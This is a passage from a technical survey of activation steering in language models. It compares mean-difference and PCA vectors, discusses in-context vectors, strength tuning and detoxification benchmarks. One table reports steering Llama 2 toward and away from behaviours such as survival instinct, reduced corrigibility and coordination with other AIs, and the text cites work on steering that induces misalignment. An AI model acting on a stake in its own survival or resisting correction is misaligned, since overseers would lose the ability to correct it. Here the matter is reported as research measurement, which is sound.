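Im and Li compared the methods on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors, using Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from hidden states at layer 13 and added it at the same layer. For each vector, they used validation questions to pick the best of six strengths from 0.5 to 3, then measured accuracy on separate test questions. They repeated this with negative strengths to steer away from the behavior.

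The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behavior. A good vector produces a high percentage when steering toward the behavior and a low one when steering away from it.

| Behavior | Mean difference, toward | Principal direction, toward | Mean difference, away | Principal direction, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 10 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 16 | 48 |
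| One-box tendency | 64 | 48 | 24 | 40 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 20 | 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 12 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 18 | 30 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 28 | 48 |

The mean difference did better in all 14 comparisons. On average, the gap between steering toward a behavior and steering away from it was 57 percentage points for the mean difference and 13 for the principal direction. For refusal, the principal direction had no visible effect on accuracy, which was 64% when steering either way. When Im and Li plotted the hidden states for corrigibility, the texts with and without the behavior differed along a line almost perpendicular to the principal direction, much as in set B.

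The mean difference did less well when the model wrote free-form answers. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the behavior and compared the ratings at strengths 1 and −1. The mean difference had the largest gap for four behaviors, and a vector from a trained classifier had the largest gap for the other three. The principal direction had close to no effect, with gaps from −0.46 to 0.14 points.

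Even some of the mean difference's wins look doubtful. On refusal, answers steered with it averaged 10 out of 10 at strength 1 and 9.6 at strength −1, while unsteered answers averaged 4.62 in Panickssery and colleagues' tests of the same model. The two teams may have graded somewhat differently, but adding and subtracting the vector both seem to have made the model refuse almost everything, so the vector had a large effect but gave little control over refusal.

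Im and Li also looked at multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favored the right answer. On these, steering with the mean difference lowered the right answer's probability by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 34 for refusal. They point out that the theorem only concerns moving a text without the property toward one with it. A hidden state that already has the property gets the same push and may overshoot. These drops are hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy overall, unless the unsteered model favored the right answer on only a minority of the questions or the two measurements used different steering strengths.

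### How far the criticism reaches

Im and Li describe the principal direction as the direction of greatest variance and note that it does not exist when all the difference vectors are identical. That is true only of a centered analysis, since an uncentered one would return exactly the shared direction and leave the researcher to choose only the strength. Their theoretical objection is therefore strongest against centered PCA, but Liu and colleagues' objective is uncentered. Im and Li name the centered method after Zou and colleagues, whose own method is not quite the same because it alternates the signs of the differences for functions.

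The multiple-choice format also put any kind of principal direction at a disadvantage. Im and Li adapted Panickssery and colleagues' pairs, in which the effect of the answer letter can cancel in a mean but not in a principal direction. If the letter's effect is larger than the behavior's, the difference vectors will look like set B, where the small number that stays the same corresponds to the behavior and the large number that changes sign corresponds to the letter. An uncentered vector might therefore have failed this test too. Rewrite pairs have no answer letters, so the result may be weak evidence about them.

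The principal directions may also have been too short. Im and Li scaled them to length 1 but left the mean differences at their natural length, and the maximum strength was only 3. They observed this problem with the classifier's vector, which pointed in much the same direction as the mean difference but was far shorter. Length probably does not explain everything, because the corrigibility vector was also nearly perpendicular to the difference it should have captured, and making it longer would not have fixed that.

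*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids the length problem by scaling its vector to the length of the mean difference. To build the vector, it aligns the signs of several leading principal directions and averages them, giving more weight to those that explain more variance. But it centers the difference vectors before finding these directions, and centering removes any difference common to all pairs.

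Im and Li's choice of layer 13 may also have helped the mean difference, since they used that method to compare layers. They also steered at only one layer, while an in-context vector acts on all of them. A principal direction that does badly at layer 13 could still be part of a joint vector that works, or errors could add up across layers. Their experiment does not show which is more likely.

The theorem concerns distances between hidden states, which are only a proxy for the quality of the output. The vector with the smallest average squared error may not produce the best text, because squared error weights every direction in the hidden state equally, while the later layers may be much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

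There is some evidence that it does not always give the best answers either. Xu and colleagues built vectors from truthful and false answers and tested both summaries on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions.

| Model and test | No vector | Mean difference | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 50.55% | 56.79% | 62.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | 43.45% | 45.90% | 45.29% |
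| Qwen2.5 1.5B, multiple choice | 55.08% | 60.10% | 59.24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, open-ended | 27.17% | 30.11% | 28.52% |

PCA was clearly better in one case, and the mean difference was slightly better in the other three. The result for the seven behaviors was far more one-sided, so the type of pair and the details of the analysis evidently matter. Panickssery and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the mean difference and PCA gave similar vectors.

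The mean difference seems the safer default because it always keeps a difference that all the pairs share. An uncentered principal direction will often be nearly the same vector, which is easy to check by comparing the two. There seems to be little good reason to use a centered principal direction when the difference vectors have consistent signs.

### What current toolkits compute

*Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference in means the most established way to build a steering vector, and several toolkits use it. The source code of tdhook averages the differences directly. The Python library steering-vectors uses the mean difference by default and offers PCA as an option, according to its *Advanced usage* documentation page. A third-party script, *train with library*, describes this PCA as uncentered because the library combines the difference vectors with their negatives.

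Dialz, by Siddique and colleagues, instead uses PCA by default and offers the mean difference as an option. The PCA formula they give is uncentered.

EasySteer has two versions of PCA with misleading names. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its hidden states, which leaves half the difference vector for one text and the negative of that half for the other. These add up to zero, so PCA's own centering step changes nothing, and the result is the same as uncentered PCA on the difference vectors. "Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the difference vectors, so a standard routine would center them and discard their mean.

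A similar problem has occurred in repeng, a library based on Zou and colleagues' code. In *Two bugs in repeng* (July 2026), the developer bamdad described the results when every pair had the same positive prompt, such as a request to talk about oceans, and a different negative one. The library's `pca_diff` option centers the difference vectors, which removes the concept along with the mean and leaves only the variation among the negative prompts. At every layer, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the top principal direction of the negative prompts alone. Vectors computed from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference. bamdad limits the claim to pairs with a constant positive prompt. If the positive prompts also vary, centering still removes the mean, but the concept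 may survive if its strength differs from pair to pair.

The same developer found that repeng could give a different vector each time it ran on identical data, because it used a randomized routine without fixing the seed. For weak or abstract concepts, the similarity between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90.

The PCA options in steering-vectors, Dialz, EasySteer and repeng all work on one layer at a time, so they do not produce the joint vector that Liu and colleagues define, even where the PCA is uncentered.

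## Adding the vector at every layer

The usual argument for adding an in-context vector while the model writes starts from what a prompt does inside an attention head.

### How a prompt shifts attention

To update a token, an attention head takes a weighted average over that token and all the earlier ones. Each token j contributes a list of numbers rⱼ, with a positive weight wⱼ that depends on how well its hidden state matches the current token's. The head's output is

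Σ wⱼrⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose the first tokens belong to a prompt, such as a set of demonstrations, and the rest to the query that follows it. Let P be the total weight on the prompt's tokens and Q the total weight on the query's. Let p be the weighted average over the prompt's tokens alone, and q the average over the query's alone. Then

output = (Pp + Qq) / (P + Q) = q + μ(p − q), where μ = P / (P + Q)

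Without the prompt, the head would output q, so the prompt has the same effect as adding the shift μ(p − q) to q. For example, if P is 3, Q is 1, p is (2, 4) and q is (6, 0), then μ is 0.75, the shift is (−3, 3) and the output is (3, 3). The equivalence is exact at the first layer. At later layers, the prompt has already changed the query's hidden states, so q also differs from its value without the prompt.

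Liu and colleagues use this identity for an instruction placed before a question. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) and *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derive it for demonstrations. All three teams conclude that adding a suitable vector could replace the prompt.

### From a varying shift to a fixed vector

The weights in the identity depend on the current token, so μ, p and q do too. The true shift can therefore vary in both size and direction from one query to the next, while αv stays the same, so the identity does not show that one fixed vector is enough. The identity also describes the output of a single attention head, whereas the researcher adds the in-context vector to the whole hidden state, after the feed-forward network. Jiang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for both mismatches.

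Building an in-context vector also doesn't involve measuring the shift that demonstrations cause, because the model processes the two texts of a contrastive pair separately. Instruction pairs match the identity most closely, since only the text before the question changes, but for rewrite pairs the identity is little more than an analogy.

Peng and colleagues tested how well several kinds of vector reproduce the shift that demonstrations cause in the hidden states of Idefics 9B, a model that answers questions about images. They computed the true shift for each query by subtracting the first answer token's hidden state without demonstrations from its hidden state with 32 demonstrations in the prompt. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the true shift and the shift that each vector caused. VQAv2 is a general set of questions about images, and the questions in OK-VQA also require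 outside knowledge.

| Vector | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| In-context vector | 0.027 | −0.190 |
| Function vector | −0.106 | 0.218 |
| Task vector | 0.486 | 0.326 |
| Trained vector | 0.742 | 0.829 |

The in-context vector's shift was almost unrelated to the true one on VQAv2 and pointed slightly away from it on OK-VQA. Peng and colleagues' trained vector is also the same for every query. They adjusted one vector per layer until the model's predictions resembled those it makes with demonstrations, while also training on the correct answers. So a fixed vector can follow the true shift fairly closely, and the in-context vector's poor match probably has more to do with how it was built than with its being fixed. Questions about images are also a hard case, because they mix counting, recognition and many other tasks.

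Jiang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each attention head and let its size vary with the query, following the formula for μ. This gave 59.64% accuracy on VQAv2, compared with 57.95% when they fixed the size. Peng and colleagues' trained vector, which is added after the feed-forward network, reached 53.71% with the same number of training examples. Moving the vectors into the heads therefore seems to have helped more than varying their size, although the two teams' methods also differ in their training objectives.

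Accuracy fell to 47.68% when Jiang and colleagues also varied the direction, using a small trained layer to compute it from the query. They suggest that a direction computed this way is more sensitive to noise from the particular demonstrations used in training. A shift that depends on the query is closer to what a prompt does, but if it is estimated poorly, it can perform worse than a good fixed shift.

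### The procedure

Liu and colleagues apply the vector as follows:

1. Give the model the query without the demonstrations or instruction.
2. At the first layer, let the model compute each token's hidden state h as usual.
3. Add the vector's part for that layer, v, multiplied by the strength α: ĥ = h + αv.
4. Rescale the sum to the original length: h̃ = ĥ × ‖h‖ / ‖ĥ‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h.
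5. Pass h̃ on to the next layer, and repeat steps 2 to 4 there and at every later layer.
6. Do the same for each new token the model writes.

The formulas treat a token's hidden states at all layers as one vector. The length of that vector can't be computed until every layer has run, so in practice it makes sense to rescale at each layer separately.

For example, suppose h is (10, 0) and αv is (0, 2). Their sum is (10, 2), which has length 10.20. Multiplying by 10/10.20 restores the original length and gives about (9.81, 1.96), so the hidden state has turned by about 11 degrees. Doubling the strength turns it by about 22 degrees.

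The size of the turn also depends on the hidden state's original direction. If h is (0, 10), it already points along the vector, so adding (0, 2) and rescaling leaves it unchanged. For a text that already has the wanted property, rescaling therefore prevents some of the overshooting that Im and Li described. Longer hidden states also turn less. The same (0, 2) turns (100, 0) by only about 1 degree.

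Liu and colleagues rescale the hidden state to disturb later parts of the model as little as possible. But rescaling limits only its length. At a very high strength, the hidden state keeps its length of 10 but points almost entirely along v, so little of the query remains in it.

For prompts that ask a model to check its own answer, Liu and colleagues use a different formula. They replace v with s, the hidden state that the same token has when the prompt is present, and divide the sum by 1 + α:

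(h + αs) / (1 + α) = (1 − β)h + βs, where β = α / (1 + α)

This is a weighted mix with the same form as the attention identity, but β replaces μ. Here the shift does depend on the query, but the researcher has to run the model with the prompt to get s.

### How shifts build up across layers

Whatever the researcher adds at layer 1 is still in the residual stream when they add the next part of the vector at layer 2. The effect accumulates, so a strength that is mild at one layer can be drastic over 32. In the earlier example, if the layers themselves add nothing and the researcher adds (0, 2) and rescales at every layer, the hidden state has turned by 11 degrees after one layer, 22 after two, 41 after four and about 73 after ten.

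In a real model, each layer also adds its own output, which it computes from the altered hidden states. A later layer may therefore amplify an earlier shift or partly undo it. Attention spreads the shift further, because the tokens a head attends to have been steered in the same way.

Adding the vector at every layer also counts some of the shift more than once, because the difference measured at layer 3 already includes whatever the model carried up from layers 1 and 2. Suppose the differences at these three layers point the same way and have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Adding all of them at full size, without rescaling, gives a total of 6 by layer 3, twice the difference measured there. Lowering the strength can correct the total, but the mix of early and late shifts still differs from the one in the original texts.

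One remedy is to recompute each vector after applying the earlier ones. *TopoSteer* tests this with mean differences on six tasks about a model's personality and values. The researchers steered up to three layers, either all at once or one at a time. When steering one layer at a time, they ran the contrastive pairs through the already steered model before choosing the next layer and computing its vector. With three layers chosen by their own method, recomputing lowered the average probability of the wanted answer by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points in four of five models and raised it by 0.15 points in the fifth. Outdated vectors were evidently not a serious problem at three layers, but they could matter more when a researcher steers every layer.

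### Steering fewer layers

Brumley and colleagues tested whether in-context vectors need to be added at every layer by adding them to only one, two or four layers in the middle of Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors steered the model less effectively in every case, which agrees with what the method's inventors had found.

Function vectors, which are normally added at a single layer, behaved differently. On mapping tasks, Brumley and colleagues found no arrangement better than the usual one, and accuracy fell considerably when they added the vector at several layers. On behavioral tasks, moving it to a later middle layer improved average performance by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved performance by up to 21.36%. When they used more than two layers, the model's fluency began to collapse.

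Brumley and colleagues infer that behavioral tasks may need a more invasive intervention and that the relevant processing may happen in the later middle layers. This also means some of the function vector's weakness on behavioral tasks came from where they added it rather than how they found it.

Changing the number of layers also changes the total amount added, which complicates the test. An in-context vector added at four layers contributes only part of what it contributes at 32, and Brumley and colleagues do not report raising the strength to compensate. Function vectors may have the opposite problem. Changing their strength had already led to incoherent text, so adding the same vector several times might fail simply because the total is too large. Tuning the strength separately for each set of layers would give a clearer answer.

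Which layers a researcher steers can matter more than how many. *TopoSteer* gives results for three layers of Qwen2.5 3B, chosen in different ways:

| Choice of three layers | Probability of the wanted answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 64.26% |
| Layers that best separate the two kinds of text | 56.41% |
| Random layers | 61.55% |
| Layers with the most varied difference vectors | 79.71% |

The last row uses a version of the paper's method. At each layer, it scales every difference vector to length 1 and finds the shortest network of lines that connects them all. It then picks the layers where this network is longest. Picking the layers where texts with and without the property are easiest to tell apart, which seems the most natural choice, did worse than no steering. On the larger Qwen2.5 7B, the choice made almost no difference. Every choice of three layers gave between 85.0% and 85.9%,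 compared with 85.2% without steering.

Adding the vector at every layer means the researcher doesn't have to choose layers, but it includes any layers where steering does harm. In Brumley and colleagues' experiment, the benefit from the other layers seems to have outweighed any such harm. A well-chosen subset could still do better than all 32 layers, since they tried only blocks in the middle.

### Choosing the strength

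Brumley and colleagues could not find one strength that suited all their tasks. They often needed a high strength to get a noticeable effect, but the strength at which the text became incoherent varied widely between tasks. For each task, they tried a range of strengths and numbers of pairs and reported the best vector.

Peng and colleagues had the same difficulty with two sets of questions and one model. The table shows the in-context vector's accuracy at each strength.

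| Strength | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 29.25% | 30.54% |
| 0.00001 | 30.00% | 30.59% |
| 0.0001 | 30.06% | 30.23% |
| 0.001 | 30.95% | 30.06% |
| 0.01 | 34.75% | 22.46% |

The vector strength that worked best on VQAv2 worked worst on OK-VQA, where the best result came from a strength so low that the vector had almost no effect.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of why too much steering fails. They study a simplified model that turns a hidden state directly into scores for the next token. Adding αv changes each token's score in proportion to α, so that

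new probability ∝ old probability × e^(αm)

Here m is a fixed number for each token. In their model, which uses the mean difference, m measures how much more likely the token is after texts with the wanted property than after texts without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formality vector has to choose among three greetings:

| Strength | "hey" (m = 0) | "hello" (m = 2) | "greetings" (m = 3) |
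|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% | 39% |
| 3 | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

As the strength increases, "hello" first becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it is more formal than "hey". A token's probability rises only while its m is above the average m, weighted by the current probabilities. That average rises with the strength and exceeds the m of one token after another, until only the tokens with the highest m are left.

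Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this rise and fall, and that tokens unrelated to the wanted property peak at lower strengths than related ones. So there is a useful range of strengths where the related tokens have become more likely but the model still has several to choose from. The peaks depend on the tokens' original probabilities, which vary by context, so the best strength does too. The proof unrealistically assumes that every concept is a separate set of words, but they confirmed its main predictions on eleven language models.

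Their analysis does not include the rescaling step. With rescaling, a very high strength causes much the same failure through a different mechanism. Every token's hidden state points in almost the same direction regardless of the query, so the model makes almost the same prediction at each step and repeats itself.

Brumley and colleagues detect this with generation entropy, which measures how varied the two- and three-word sequences in a text are. In one of their examples, the open model Pythia 6.9B responded to a toxic sentence with only line breaks and the label "A:", repeated many times. In another, it kept repeating "However, the law". The vectors in these examples were built from question-and-answer pairs. On behavioral tasks, such vectors could cause a breakdown even at low strengths.

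*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tests steering at only a random share of token positions. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, repetition rose steadily with the share of positions steered, and so did perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model rates as less probable. The best strength per token tended to rise as the share fell. In-context vectors act on every token, so they are at the end of this range with the most repetition and the highest perplexity, but steering fewer tokens would also weaken the effect unless the strength went up.

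### Adapting the push to the input

If the best strength depends on the context, an obvious improvement is to let the strength vary. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this separately for each token and layer. They compute a number g between 0 and 1 and mix the original hidden state with the steered one:

(1 − g)h + g(h + αv) = h + gαv

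The factor g scales the strength of the vector. It comes from a small classifier at each layer, which the researchers train to tell texts with an unwanted property, such as toxicity, from neutral ones. A token that looks toxic gets the vector at nearly full strength, and a harmless one gets almost none of it.

This also limits the build-up across layers. If the early layers have moved a hidden state away from the toxic side, g is lower at later layers, so the push shrinks. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that combining their method with existing steering methods, including contrastive activation addition, consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's other abilities. The method suits detoxification because most inputs need no correction. It would help less with a task such as making every reply formal, where the push is nearly always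 needed.

Other methods adapt the direction or the layer to each input. *IDEEA* (2026) prepares several directions by matching clusters of internal states, then picks either the direction most aligned with the model's current state or the one for the nearest cluster. It needs no training, but it steers only a selected set of attention heads. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor by trying out candidate layers, then uses it to choose the layer for each input.

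All of these methods are less simple than an in-context vector, which needs only a few pairs and one strength. In their work on reasoning, Liu and colleagues kept the fixed vector but ran each problem at 20 strengths and selected among the answers, because they had no automatic way to find the best strength.

### The running cost

Adding and rescaling a vector takes very little computation. In Llama 2 7B, it takes just under a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 14 billion for the model itself, or about two for each weight. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' classifier adds only about 8,200 operations per token at each steered layer of a model this size.

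Demonstrations cost much more. Peng and colleagues measured the average cost of one pass through Idefics 9B for 1,000 queries.

| Method | Tokens | Trillions of operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 38 | 0.935 | 56.69 ms |
| Query with trained vector | 38 | 0.936 | 56.81 ms |
| 4 demonstrations | 107 | 3.568 | 92.44 ms |
| 16 demonstrations | 330 | 12.341 | 266.13 ms |
| 32 demonstrations | 633 | 23.364 | 468.55 ms |

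With 32 demonstrations, the model needed about 25 times as many operations and about 8 times as much time as with the vector. This test used the trained vector, but the model adds an in-context vector at every layer in the same way, so using one should take about the same amount of computation and time.

The comparison assumes that the model reprocesses the demonstrations for each query. Storing the results removes most of the extra computation, and the main drawback is then the memory they take up. For each stored token, Llama 2 7B keeps two lists of 4,096 numbers at every layer, or 262,144 numbers in all. An in-context vector takes up half as much space as one stored token. At two bytes per number, 600 tokens of demonstrations need about 315 megabytes, and the vector needs about a quarter of a megabyte.

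Preparing the vector also takes computation. The model has to process both texts of every pair, and the researcher then has to search for a good strength by generating and scoring text at each candidate value. This is little extra work if the model will perform the task thousands of times, but for a handful of queries, leaving the demonstrations in the prompt may well take less computation overall.

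## Results on style and safety tasks

A vector for a behavioral task should change one property of a text and preserve the rest. Detoxification, for example, should remove toxicity while keeping the original meaning and natural phrasing. Published tests of in-context vectors have mostly measured toxicity, with some measurement of repetition and very little of whether the meaning is preserved.

### Scoring a rewrite

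Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, score detoxification on all of these requirements. For each toxic text x and its rewrite y, they multiply three numbers between 0 and 1, and then they average the products over n texts:

J = (1/n) Σ style(yᵢ) × similarity(xᵢ, yᵢ) × fluency(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The style score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is not toxic. The similarity score compares numerical summaries of the two texts' meanings. The fluency score measures how closely the rewrite resembles one written by a person, which the paper acknowledges is a coarse approximation of fluency.

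Because the formula multiplies, failing on one requirement ruins the whole score. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Answer to a toxic sentence | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Repeated punctuation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Good rewrite | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

On style alone, the refusal and the repeated punctuation would both beat the good rewrite.

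### The detoxification and sentiment tests

Brumley and colleagues tested in-context vectors and function vectors on two behavioral tasks. For detoxification, they started from ParaDetox, a dataset of more than 10,000 toxic English sentences that crowd workers had paraphrased in neutral language. They kept the sentences GPT-4 graded as most toxic and had it write new clean versions, which gave 1,057 pairs. For sentiment, they took 1,000 one-star reviews from Yelp. GPT-4 shortened each review to at most 25 words and wrote a positive version.

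A safety classifier from ParlAI, a toolkit for dialogue research, graded the detoxification answers. An answer failed only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.9 of being unsafe, so an answer at 0.8 still passed. For sentiment, a classifier called SiEBERT had to label the answer positive. This is a stricter kind of test than the one for detoxification, where an answer only had to avoid looking clearly unsafe.

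In the main comparison, Brumley and colleagues used rewrite pairs and Llama 2 7B Chat. The in-context vectors did better than the function vectors on both tasks, and the best in-context vectors usually had only a minor effect on fluency. On the sentiment task, the function vectors made positive answers rarer than they were with no vector.

The comparison somewhat favors in-context vectors, because Brumley and colleagues tuned them for each task but did not tune the function vectors, which they applied at a layer that turned out not to be the best one for behavioral tasks.

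### Higher scores and more repetition

The appendix also has results for vectors built from question-and-answer pairs. These vectors steered more strongly than the ones in the main comparison and did more damage to the text.

| Task and measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification: answers that passed | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Detoxification: distinct words | 83.2% | 82.1% | 47.4% |
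| Detoxification: generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment: answers that passed | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Sentiment: distinct words | 97.2% | 96.9% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment: generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

The drop in entropy, from 3.52 to 2.37, is large. If the unit is bits, as is usual, the drop is equivalent to going from a text with about 11 equally common word sequences to one with about five.

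The paper is unclear about which model produced the detoxification results. The table's caption lists Pythia 6.9B, but the column heading lists the base version of Llama 2 7B. Elsewhere in the paper, the sample detoxification outputs come from Pythia, but the description of the experiments mentions Llama 2 7B. For sentiment, the caption and heading both list Llama 2 7B Chat.

The function vector's 40.5% on detoxification has a spread of ±33.1 points, so it is weak evidence that function vectors make a model more toxic. The sentiment figure varies much less, at 15.4% ± 1.6 against a baseline of 23.8% ± 2.1.

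Brumley and colleagues also excluded very repetitive answers from the success rates. They graded an answer only if its generation entropy was above 2.0, and they considered a vector only if at least 60% of its answers could be graded. They do not report what share of answers they excluded. If only the minimum 60% were gradable, a 96.2% success rate would mean that 58% of all answers were both gradable and non-toxic, which is worse than the 67.2% without a vector. The same calculation for sentiment gives 52%, still more than twice the baseline, so the sentiment result is more secure than the toxicity result.

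The cutoff does not separate good text from bad precisely either. Short answers have low entropy even when they repeat nothing. An answer of five different words, for example, contains only four two-word sequences and three three-word sequences, which puts its entropy below 2.0. Some of the ungraded answers may therefore have been short but good.

### What the classifiers miss

A safety classifier detects harmful content, so a blank or garbled answer can pass. The entropy cutoff removes the worst of these answers but keeps anything fluent. If the model declines to discuss an insult, its answer passes even though it isn't a detoxified version of the insult. A polite answer on an unrelated subject would pass too.

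The test is easy to pass. Without a vector, the model passed 67.2% of the time, even though its prompt contained only the toxic sentence after the letter Q, followed by the letter A, with no instruction to detoxify it. Brumley and colleagues did not score whether the answers kept the meaning of the originals, so their results cannot show how many of the additional passes with a vector were real detoxifications.

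What the model should preserve is less obvious for sentiment. In one example, a customer complained that a car rental firm had refused to match a price and had clueless staff. The steered model answered, "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" This keeps the subjects of the complaint but reverses the facts. That is arguably what the task requires, since Brumley and colleagues describe it as turning a negative sentence into a positive continuation, but the answer would be false as a rewrite of the customer's review. Another steered answer, to a complaint about a restaurant, was blank.

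Perplexity, a common check on fluency, can also be misleading. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tested several steering methods on diffusion language models, which fill in all the words of a text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. When they used one method to steer several properties at once on the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA, average perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3, but fluency ratings from a language model judge fell from 3.56 to 2.20 out of 5. Repetitive text can have good perplexity because it is easy to predict. Zhou and colleagues therefore switched to the judge's ratings for LLaDA. They also checked the judge against people, and it matched their consensus on fluency 73% of the time.

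### The "Paraphrase:" instruction

According to Brumley and colleagues, the original in-context vector experiments on these tasks used prompts with "Paraphrase:" after each test sentence to encourage the model to reword it. Brumley and colleagues dropped the word to see the effect of the vector without help from the prompt.

With "Paraphrase:" in the prompt, the model already has an instruction to reword the sentence, so the vector only has to influence the style. Without it, the vector also has to make the model reword the sentence. If the vector doesn't do this, the model may reply to the sentence instead, and the classifier will accept the reply if it is polite.

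Both versions are reasonable experiments, but their scores are not comparable. The version without the instruction tests whether a vector can replace a prompt, while the other tests whether a vector can adjust a task the prompt has already set, which is probably closer to how a developer would use one. The version with the instruction also needs its own baseline, because rewording a sentence can remove some of the toxicity even without a vector. An instruction to paraphrase the sentence politely would be an even stronger baseline.

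### Another test on ParaDetox

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, compared in-context vectors with other methods for detoxifying ParaDetox sentences using Llama 2 7B. Their own method averages the hidden states of toxic texts at layer 16 and subtracts that average from every token's hidden state at the same layer during generation. Because it uses no clean texts, it doesn't need contrastive pairs.

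The paper reports a toxicity score and ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference. The last column below is a rough version of the joint score, without fluency. It multiplies the non-toxic share by ROUGE, using dataset averages because per-sentence scores are not available.

| Method | Toxicity | ROUGE | Rough joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unsteered | 71.60 | 73.15 | 0.21 |
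| Demonstrations in the prompt | 66.81 | 74.19 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.94 | 57.32 | 0.29 |
| Subtracting the toxic average | 37.66 | 61.27 | 0.38 |
| In-context vector | 39.54 | 65.97 | 0.40 |

Toxicity fell by 32 points while ROUGE fell by only 7, so the steered model cannot have been producing mostly blanks, refusals or unrelated replies. Together, the two scores are better evidence for in-context vectors than the safety classifier alone. The unsteered model scored high on both toxicity and ROUGE, which suggests that it often repeated its input nearly word for word.

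These results call for caution. Chytas and Singh do not state whether they ran the in-context vector themselves or took its scores from earlier work, so the conditions may differ between rows. Fine-tuning trains the model directly on the dataset, so it is surprising that it loses to methods that do no training. The fine-tuned model may have been a weak example of fine-tuning. ROUGE also measures shared wording rather than shared meaning, so a sentence that loses the word "not" keeps most of its overlap with the reference text.

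The simpler method, subtracting an average of toxic texts, scores nearly as well, so the pairs may not be necessary. Much of the benefit may come from moving away from toxic content in general rather than from matching each toxic sentence with a clean version.

### Toxicity results for other steering vectors

The other recent toxicity experiments use different kinds of vectors, so they cannot confirm the results above. But some measure side effects that the tests of in-context vectors left out.

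Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gave models prompts designed to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations. They built their vectors from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by more than 3%. Contrastive activation addition cut toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 18.5% to 4.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Varying the strength with the input reduced these figures further, to 9.8% and 3.5%.

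Those limits matter because a fixed vector also acts on texts that need no correction. To illustrate this without printing toxic text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and gave it the unrelated prompt "Once upon a time". Without steering, the model continued with a story about an old man in a forest, but with the fixed vector it wrote about creating a "User" class in a computer program. Brumley and colleagues tested detoxification only on toxic sentences, so their scores would not reflect this kind of damage.

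*CausalDetox* (2026) steers a selected set of attention heads and reports toxicity, perplexity and fluency on three datasets, including ParaDetox. The method reached the lowest toxicity on most of the four main models, with perplexity comparable to that of the other methods.

Adding toxicity is much harder than removing it. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) built mean-difference vectors from 100 pairs per property and applied them to 13 models summarizing conversations, news and scientific papers. A toxicity vector had almost no effect until its strength reached about 2, when the summaries were already breaking down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. If they are right, detoxification may be a fairly easy test for a chat model, since the vector pushes the model in a direction that training already favors. Braun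 and colleagues could not measure how well a vector removes toxicity, because the summaries contained almost none to begin with.

### Formality, slang and emotion

The recent evidence on formality also comes from other vectors. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B toward and away from informal language using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To find features for slang, they compared sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as a movie that was "straight fire" and a fire in London. This keeps the word constant, much as a good contrastive pair does. Their steering vector is the average direction of ten features that responded to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian.

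They then asked GPT-4o mini to rate the formality of the steered text from 0 to 1. Formality fell as the strength rose in all nine languages tested, including six that were not used to find the features. In those six, average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. The correlation between strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese and English. Based on the squared correlations, strength accounts for only about 11% to 26% of the variation between individual texts, so it gives a user limited control over any one answer.

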